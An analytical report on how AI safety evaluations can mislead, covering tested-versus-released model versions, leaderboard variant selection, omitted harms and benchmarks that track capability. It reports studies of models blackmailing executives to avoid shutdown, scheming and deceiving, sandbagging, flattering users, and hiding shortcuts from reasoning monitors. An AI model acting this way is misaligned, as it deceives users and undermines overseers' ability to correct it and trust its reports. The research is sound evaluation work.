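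Only Anthropic got credit for naming the version it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall call that credit partial. Anthropic says it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but for some dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the maximum is a cautious way to look for danger, but that score may belong to a model that no customer can use.

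Seven of the nine companies publish safety metrics and six compare versions, so Abraham and Bucknall don't take the zeros to mean that these companies fail to do serious safety testing. They object that nothing links the published results to the system a user later receives. Change logs help little, because eight providers keep one but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behavior of existing models.

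How much the missing link matters depends on how much proof outsiders should be able to demand. If developers only need to print the exact version name beside their safety results, Anthropic nearly does so already and the others easily could. Abraham and Bucknall want a way to confirm, without relying on the developer's word, that the weights, system prompt and filters behind an API response match those in the evaluation. The model host Replicate partly provides this by labeling each deployed model with a hash, a string of characters computed from the content itself. A tester who records the hash can later check that nothing has changed. For this to work with a system card, the developer would also have to publish the hash of the version it tested.

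Outsiders could instead rerun the safety tests on the current system, but Abraham and Bucknall judge that six of the nine providers restrict this in their terms. Of those six, only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. The other five prohibit building competing products, which a company could interpret broadly enough to cover benchmarking.

The scorecard measures disclosure, so it cannot show how often companies change a system silently or how much safer or less safe the changes make it. DeepSeek listed its ten releases in its public release notes, so those were not silent. The study does show that a reader who applies a system card's numbers to today's product is trusting the company not to have changed anything important.

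### Llama 4's two versions

In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that did well on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard turned out to be different from the one Meta had released for download. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta's launch announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417. Meta had optimized this version for conversation. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news article about the launch.

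LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, responded by releasing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In these, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder (2025) reported. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model. Meta defended itself by saying that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Even so, Meta did not tell readers that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

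LMArena then ranked the released version. It came in below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The article quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place. Models with similar scores can be many places apart, so the fall from second to 32nd doesn't by itself show how much worse the released version was.

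Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so neither ranking was a safety result. The same substitution could happen in a safety test, though, and would be harder to catch with a closed model. Maverick's weights were public, so LMArena could run the released version itself. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena does not guarantee that a ranked version matches the one available through the developer's API. They also found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before the Llama 4 launch.

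### Testing before the model is finished

With Claude Opus 4, by contrast, the tested version looked worse than the one that was released. Before the release in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, to assess an early snapshot. Apollo found that, when deception would help it reach its goal, the snapshot "schemes and deceives at such high rates" that Anthropic should not deploy it, even internally. Apollo also judged the snapshot not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Fortune (2025) reported the advice against deployment when Anthropic released the finished model.

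Anthropic published Apollo's findings in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and wrote that they largely matched its own observations of the snapshot. Anthropic believed that most, but not all, of what Apollo saw came from the snapshot's severe tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, a flaw Anthropic had not yet fixed when Apollo ran the tests.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, quoting Apollo's finding as a fact about the released Claude Opus 4 overstates the danger. But the explanation comes from the developer, and confirming that the fix worked would require repeating Apollo's tests of the snapshot on the final version.

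An early test can also make the finished model look too safe. If an early version has one glaring flaw, auditors may spend their limited time on it and miss subtler problems that remain in the released model. Later training can add skills, so an early test of hacking ability may understate what the finished model can do.

Developers sometimes pool several versions in one check. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. The transcripts came from dangerous-capability tests of four versions: two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a "helpful-only" snapshot trained to comply with requests instead of refusing harmful ones. This is a reasonable way to find out whether sandbagging happens at all, but a rate calculated from the pool would match the released model's rate only if all four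 versions behaved alike.

### Developer interface or consumer app

Testers like developer interfaces because a program can send thousands of questions through them. In 2024, one group had about 50 experts test five models on election information through these interfaces, and they rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organizers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* covers a smaller 2024 test of free consumer versions, with six election questions for each of four chatbots. The companies' models had previously answered these questions inaccurately, so the test could show whether old failures persisted but not how often the chatbots were wrong in general.

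AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that has also tested chatbots on elections, argues that API access alone does not allow fully realistic investigations. An October 2026 test by Innovating for the Public Good led to a dispute over this issue. In the October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic pointed to safeguards that may have been off in the developer interface, while Innovating for the Public Good pointed to its comparable web results.

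Anthropic's objection was plausible. In its April post on election safeguards, Anthropic said that every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer site, includes a system prompt with instructions on political neutrality. The post also described a banner on the site that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Somebody using the developer interface would not see that banner.

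An average could also obscure a difference between the interfaces. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Claude's answers came through each interface. An overall error rate of 33% could then mean 33% on both, or 50% on the developer interface and 16% on the web. The nonprofit's web comparison is evidence against a gap that large, so it is hard to blame the interface for most of Claude's errors. A stronger check would ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and report each error rate separately.

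It would also have to settle whether to count the banner. If the answer below the banner gives a wrong deadline, a grader who reads only the text would mark Claude wrong on either interface, but a voter who clicked on the banner might still get the right date. Grading the text alone is appropriate for measuring Claude's accuracy, but assessing whether voters end up misinformed requires looking at the whole screen.

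Anthropic's own election tests don't resolve the dispute, because a model could do well on them and still give a voter the wrong deadline. In one test, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, which checked whether it refuses harmful election requests and helps with legitimate ones. In another, it searched the web for 92% of questions about the midterms.

The products were also changing during the month of the test. On October 15, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would start drawing on data from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote. On October 20, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that its Democracy Works integration was live in ChatGPT across the United States. An October error rate for ChatGPT may therefore combine answers from before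 and after the change, even if every question went through the consumer app.

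## Which behaviors get tested

An evaluator who has the right version of a model still has to decide what to test it for. Nobody can test everything a general-purpose model might do, so every system card covers some harms and omits others.

### The harms developers leave out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected the reports that developers published with 186 model releases, plus 248 later sources, mostly third-party studies and leaderboards. They searched these for seven kinds of social impact, from biased outputs to the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

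Each source received a score from 0 to 3 in each category. A 0 means the source reports no evaluation, and a 1 means it mentions one only vaguely, such as "we check for X". A 2 means it gives a concrete result but explains little of the method, and a 3 means it gives enough detail for a reader to understand what the evaluators did. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

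These scores measure how detailed the reporting is, not how safe the model is. A developer gets a 3 for thoroughly documenting a test its model failed and a 0 for saying nothing about a harmless model. Reuel and colleagues did not judge the quality of the tests.

The two averages also treat missing reports differently. Every release counts in all seven categories, so a developer that reports nothing about privacy gets a zero for privacy. Third-party scores exist only where somebody published an evaluation, so a model that no outsider evaluated for privacy doesn't lower the third-party average. Of the 1,302 launch-time scores (186 releases times seven categories), 873 are zeros. Leaving them out raises the launch-time average from about 0.56 to about 1.7. (The 0.77 appears to include tests that developers published after launch, which tend to be more detailed.) Developers' reports are still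 less detailed than outsiders', but much of the gap comes from how often developers report nothing.

| Category | Releases with no evaluation reported | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
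| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labor | 92% | 0 |

Outside evaluators test what they have access to. Anyone with an account can check whether a model produces hate speech, but only the developer knows how many people labeled its training data and what it paid them. Just 15 of the 186 launch reports (8.06%) covered this labor, and no third party reported on it.

Reporting has declined at several companies. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only mentioned them vaguely for the latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to about 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. The average score for bias, however, rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its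 highest since early 2023, although this was based on only 11 releases.

The study excluded evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. If a company cut back its bias testing to spend more time on bioweapons testing, only the cut would show up in these scores.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations, five of them at for-profit companies. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said of bias that "it's something we downplay", citing the political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. An academic thought companies concentrate on toxic content because it threatens their reputations.

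If these accounts are right, some results are not missing at random, because companies avoid topics on which they expect to look bad. But interviewees also said that many of these harms lack good tests, which take a long time to design. The researchers interviewed only ten people, whom they found through their own contacts and referrals, so the interviews cannot show how many of the missing results each reason explains.

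Public benchmarks also concentrate on familiar problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. A typical example is a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already understand, and only two look for entirely unforeseen behavior. Testing known risks is sensible because there is evidence for them, but a model that passes all 170 benchmarks could still have a problem that nobody has thought to look for. Only about a third of the benchmarks list the risks they leave out.

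### Tests that almost guarantee progress

A company that wants to show its new model is safer than the last can choose from dozens of safety benchmarks, and on some of them almost any more capable model will score better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

To see which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in subjects such as math, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They arranged every safety score so that higher means safer, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's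 ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
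| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −37% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

Suppose a company trains a larger model and does no new safety work. If the model follows the pattern in this table, it will probably do better than its predecessor on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge. The company could publish only the first two results and report progress without stating a false number, while a critic could publish only the other two and report the opposite. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability.

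The choice of metric can have the same effect as the choice of benchmark. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common metric, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), and lower is better. For yes-or-no outcomes it splits into two parts:

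Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence. The first part measures miscalibration. The second shrinks as p approaches 1, so a more accurate model tends to get a better score even if it is no better calibrated.

A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where the first term measures miscalibration. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims 80% confidence is less well calibrated, yet it gets a better Brier score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a metric based only on miscalibration had a 20.1% correlation.

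A benchmark can measure something worthwhile even if its scores rise with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whether the improvement came from safety research or from more training data. But the improvement does not show that a company has made its models safer overall, since the same increase in capability can also make them more useful for building weapons.

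Later work supports the idea that some behaviors do not improve with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions in simulated agent tasks, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and among the most prone to dangerous actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much less prone to them than most models rated more capable.

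In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another for ranking models. They ran up to 22 models through four benchmarks. Among the 18 models that completed the three main ones, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out. It was also the worst at recognizing harmless behavior on R-Judge, where models judge from records whether agents' actions were unsafe. It came second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.

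The benchmarks measure different things, so their results don't have to agree. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. This reverses the safetywashing problem, because a model's score may get worse as it becomes more capable, even if it is no more willing to do harm.

R-Judge's main metric can also reward a model that does no judging. The metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its verdicts are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

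Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample of models can suggest a relationship between two tests. With seven models, safety on AgentHarm and recognition of harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

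The same caution applies to correlations with capability. Among 21 models, those with higher scores on two knowledge tests were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). Adding newer models, for a total of 40, weakened the correlation to −0.16, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the underlying relationship changed. *Safetywashing* reports figures for models and benchmarks from 2024, and it recommends rechecking a benchmark's correlation with capability because that correlation can change as developers adopt new training methods.

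### Training toward the test

Developers can train their models on a published test. Doing so improves the tested behavior, but untested behaviors may not improve with it.

Suppose a model has ten bad habits and shows each in 20% of the situations where it could. Evaluators test two of the ten, and their average of 20% correctly describes all ten. The developer then trains against those two until each falls to 2%. The tests now show an average of 2%, but the other eight habits remain at 20%, so the average across all ten is 16.4%. The two tested habits are no longer representative of the ten, even though the evaluators chose them fairly and didn't change the tests.

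In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced being shut down in fictional scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's first attempt to fix this, which its researchers call the obvious one. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take it.

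The test averaged results for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime. Training on scenarios resembling the test cut the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Adding the AI's ethical reasons to the training transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

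A much smaller dataset on a different subject produced the same improvement on the test. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, but the AI itself has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. The model trained on this advice also did better than the others on a broader alignment assessment. Two models could therefore both score about 1% on the original test and still behave differently elsewhere, and someone who saw only that test could not tell them apart.

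The experiments used older models, and the broader assessment was Anthropic's own, but a released model shows the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which did not receive this training. So a low score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of good behavior if the developer trained on similar cases. Training can also generalize well, as it did with the advice dataset, but checking whether it has requires new tests that the developer has not trained on.

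Training can also hide a behavior from tests. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search that reasoning for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

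A developer that monitored only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement in honesty. Much of it came from the model learning not to mention its shortcuts, so the 61% overstates how much its behavior improved. Google could detect this because it could identify shortcuts even when the model did not mention them. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

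### The sycophancy test that OpenAI did not run

Sometimes a developer has no test for the behavior that goes wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

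In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard evaluations had looked good before the launch, and that the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI was researching sycophancy at the time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch measured it. The company launched the new version because of the positive results.

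A suitable test was easy to imagine. Ren and colleagues had included a public sycophancy benchmark in their study nine months earlier, and it was one of the benchmarks on which more capable models did worse. OpenAI's good evaluation scores were probably accurate for the behaviors they covered, so reading the results more carefully would not have helped.

The A/B test had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Because people often like flattery, a test of whether users like the new model will tend to favor the same behavior that such a reward encourages.

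OpenAI's update looked safe on every behavior the company had scored. The problem was sycophancy, which it had not scored, so it had no bad result to hide. OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds to block a launch.

### Scenarios built to provoke misconduct

The choice of behaviors can also make models look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. The best-known example is the blackmail scenario from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) that Anthropic later trained against. An AI with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs of one version.

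Very few users give an AI model such information, a goal to protect and a few minutes to act. The 96% is the probability of blackmail given this situation, so to estimate how often blackmail happens in practice, we have to multiply it by how often the situation arises. If that were once in ten million sessions (an invented figure), blackmail would occur in about one session in 10.4 million. Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark results with estimates of real-world prevalence in this way, and show that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk.

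Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, made a broader criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared it to 1970s experiments that tried to teach apes sign language. Researchers then were impressed by anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. It was hard to tell whether she had invented a name for the swan or had just signed two things she saw. Later analysis of another chimpanzee, Nim, found that much of his signing imitated his teachers.

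Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research has repeated some of these mistakes by relying too heavily on anecdotes, often omitting control conditions, and describing models in terms of human motives that the evidence does not establish. In the blackmail scenario, for example, a control would measure how often the model sends the same threatening email when nobody plans to shut it down. Without that comparison, a high rate of blackmail does not show that the model was trying to preserve itself.

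The usual reply is that these experiments test whether a behavior can occur, not how often it does. The 2025 blackmail study reported that its researchers had seen no evidence of such behavior in real deployments and had deliberately limited the model's alternatives. Engineers similarly crash cars into walls to learn what happens in a crash, without trying to estimate how often people drive into walls.

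Ordinary conversations are a poor place to look for rare behavior. If a model does something terrible in one session out of 10,000, a tester who samples 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The tester would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. A product with ten million sessions a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. Testers can find the behavior before that happens by designing scenarios that make it likely.

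How much such a scenario reveals depends partly on whether the model treats it as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude may read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and act as AIs usually do in such stories. In one of their sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about Claude's intended character, emphasizing stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results suggest that the rate of misbehavior depends heavily on how the scenario is written and what the model has learned about how AI characters behave.

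The original study has some evidence that the behavior is not just play-acting. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. The researchers did not assign runs to these two groups at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the difference. Even a model that treats the situation as a story can cause real harm if it has access to a real email account.

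*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) has since added four case studies in which frontier models acting as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data or coached whistleblowers. Each is evidence that a frontier model can fail in that way, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

Evaluators learn more about frequency from provoked scenarios when they give the same ones to many models. In the fictional blackmail and leaking scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, Mistral-Large misbehaved in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. A gap that large under identical provocation is a reason to examine Mistral-Large more closely before giving it access to a customer's files, though the rates don't predict how often an office assistant built on either model would leak them.

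## Testing several variants privately and publishing the best

By the end of training, a developer often has several candidate versions of the same model. If it tests them all and publishes only the best score, that score will usually be better than the version's true performance, even if the test is fair and the developer reports the result honestly. The winning version probably scored well partly by luck, which won't carry over to real use. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

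The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which Meta's customized Llama 4 ranked second. Outside researchers and the leaderboard's operator have argued in detail about how much private testing distorts its scores. Those scores don't measure safety, but the same mathematics applies when a developer chooses among safety results.

### How votes become scores

Simply counting how many head-to-head votes each model wins would favor a model that happened to face weak opponents, so Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that people also use to rank athletes and video-game players. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

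P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts each strength β into a score of 1000 + 174β (174 ≈ 400 / ln 10). Two models with the same score should each win half of their matchups against each other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

The method can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as both were matched against some of the same models. But it assumes that the votes are a representative sample, that people keep asking similar questions over time, and that a chain of matchups connects every model to every other.

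Even if all of this holds, a score based on a limited number of votes includes some luck. For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of β is 2/√n, or about 347/√n points on the leaderboard's scale. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, 6.3 after 3,000 and 2 after 30,000.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analyzed 2 million Chatbot Arena battles (head-to-head votes) covering 243 models and 42 providers. They found that companies could enter several unreleased variants under code names, see the scores privately, and publish only the score of the variant they preferred. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

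The operator's public data left out these private tests. To count them, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

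Asking a model who made it is not very reliable. Two of Meta's 27 variants gave only one identifying answer each, and some experimental models from the leaderboard's own operator answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers could not identify the makers of 14 other private models, so the counts could be too low. The counts cover only three months, which happened to include Meta's preparations for Llama 4.

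Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they ran two experiments with Cohere's Aya Vision models. In one, they submitted two copies of the same model without telling the operator. In the other, they submitted two different variants that were both strong candidates for release.

| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked between them |
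|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 (+21/−22) | 1069 (+19/−23) | 4 |
| Different variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 (+18/−23) | 1097 (+29/−25) | 9 |

The intervals for the identical copies overlap heavily, as expected. With this much noise, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a company can still use a gap that size to move past four competitors by entering the same model twice and keeping the better score.

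One variant was probably better than the other, even though their intervals overlap slightly. If these are 95% intervals, the interval for the 38-point difference runs from roughly 4 to 72, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the difference very uncertain.

The researchers also simulated a company testing many variants, but the revised paper gives conflicting results. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20. The lower figure is more plausible. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a 100-point gain from 10 would require about 65. The two Aya-Vision-32B scores are consistent with a standard deviation of 27, but two scores are too few to estimate it.

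### The operator's reply

LMArena (now Arena) rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting first to the simulation. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticizes a version in which 20 variants produced a gain of 100 points. According to the note, that simulation drew scores from a bell curve with a mean of 1200 and an arbitrary variance, then plotted the highest. A larger variance would have produced a larger gain, regardless of what happens on the real leaderboard. The revised paper describes a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, but its result still depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

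Arena also ran its own simulation, using real leaderboard data and giving every variant the same quality. In it, the highest of 50 scores would be about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. Arena added that even this error would disappear over time, because users keep voting after a model's release and the new votes are independent of the lucky ones that helped it win.

The operator's final argument was that private testing is useful because variants of a model really differ, and a good benchmark should help developers find the best one. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that if testing before release helps a company build a model that millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing".

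Arena disputed the claim of favoritism too. It wrote that any company could submit as many variants as the platform had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

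### How much of the gain is real

The two sides were partly arguing about different quantities. Singh and colleagues counted the whole difference between the best variant's score and the average as bias, while Arena counted only the part due to luck. A short derivation separates these quantities.

Suppose a developer tests N variants. Their true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σt. Each score equals the variant's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σe. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σt² + σe²), and the highest of them is on average

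μ + m(N) × √(σt² + σe²)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50.

To find out how good the winner really is, we can use the fact that a high score is partly due to quality and partly due to noise. If a variant scores x points above the mean, its true quality is on average x × σt²/(σt² + σe²) points above the mean. The winner's expected true quality is therefore

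μ + m(N) × σt² / √(σt² + σe²)

Subtracting this from the expected score gives the amount by which the published score overstates the model's own quality:

m(N) × σe² / √(σt² + σe²)

With 20 variants and noise of 10 points, the results are:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Winner's score above average | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 18.7 | 0 | 18.7 |
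| 5 | 20.9 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 33.4 | 8.4 |

When the variants are identical, the developer gains almost 19 points without improving anything. When true quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer gains about 26 points, and half of that gain is real. As the true differences grow, the total gain increases but the part due to luck shrinks, because the variant with the highest score is more likely to be the best one. A large gain from private testing is therefore not by itself evidence that the published score is badly wrong.

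This supports Arena's objection to the simulation. If each of the 20 variants in the revised simulation had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would come from luck. The rest would reflect real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

The formula also broadly supports Arena's estimate of how many points luck adds. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, it gives 14 points, compared with Arena's 11. The paper's appendix gives 17.7 because it replaces m(N) with √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too high for small numbers of variants. All three estimates are far below 100 points. With only 1,000 votes per variant, however, luck would add about 25 points.

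New votes remove the luck from a score, and how quickly they do so depends on whether Arena keeps the private votes. If it keeps them, the remaining error is the original error multiplied by the private votes' share of the total. A score that is 12 points too high after 3,000 private votes would still be about 6 points too high after 3,000 new votes, and 1.2 points too high after 27,000 new votes. If Arena discarded the private votes, the luck would be gone immediately, although the new score would be noisy at first.

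Whether the rest of the gain is a problem depends on what people use the leaderboard for. Suppose two companies are equally good at training models, and that variants' true quality and the noise in their scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points. One company tests 20 variants and releases the winner, while the other tests only one. The first company's published score will be about 26 points higher on average, but its model will be only about 13 points better. Someone choosing between the two models will therefore overestimate the difference by about 13 points. Someone using the scores to judge which company is better at training models will overestimate the difference by all 26, because the companies are equally good.

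"Real" here also means only that voters would keep preferring the model. A variant may win because it is more accurate, or because it writes longer answers with more emoticons, as Meta's experimental Llama 4 did. Private testing favors both kinds of variant, and collecting more votes would not show which kind had won.

To see how far training could improve performance on this kind of test, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. The copy trained without Arena data beat a small Llama model 23.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the copy trained with 30% Arena data and 49.9% for the copy trained with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the copy without Arena data scored 66.5%, and the other two scored slightly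 lower, at 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. That is a reasonable objection to the paper's headline claim of a 112% relative gain (49.9 versus 23.5). The experiment does show that a model can improve a lot on prompts from a leaderboard without getting better at something else, though not how much of any company's actual ranking came from this.

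### The lowest of several attack-success rates

A developer can do the same with a safety test. Suppose the test measures the attack-success rate, the share of attempts to get a harmful answer that succeed. The developer has 20 variants, each with a true rate of 10%, and tests each one on its own random sample of 200 attacks, so each result has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 results will be about 6% on average, although the variant that produced it is no safer than the others.

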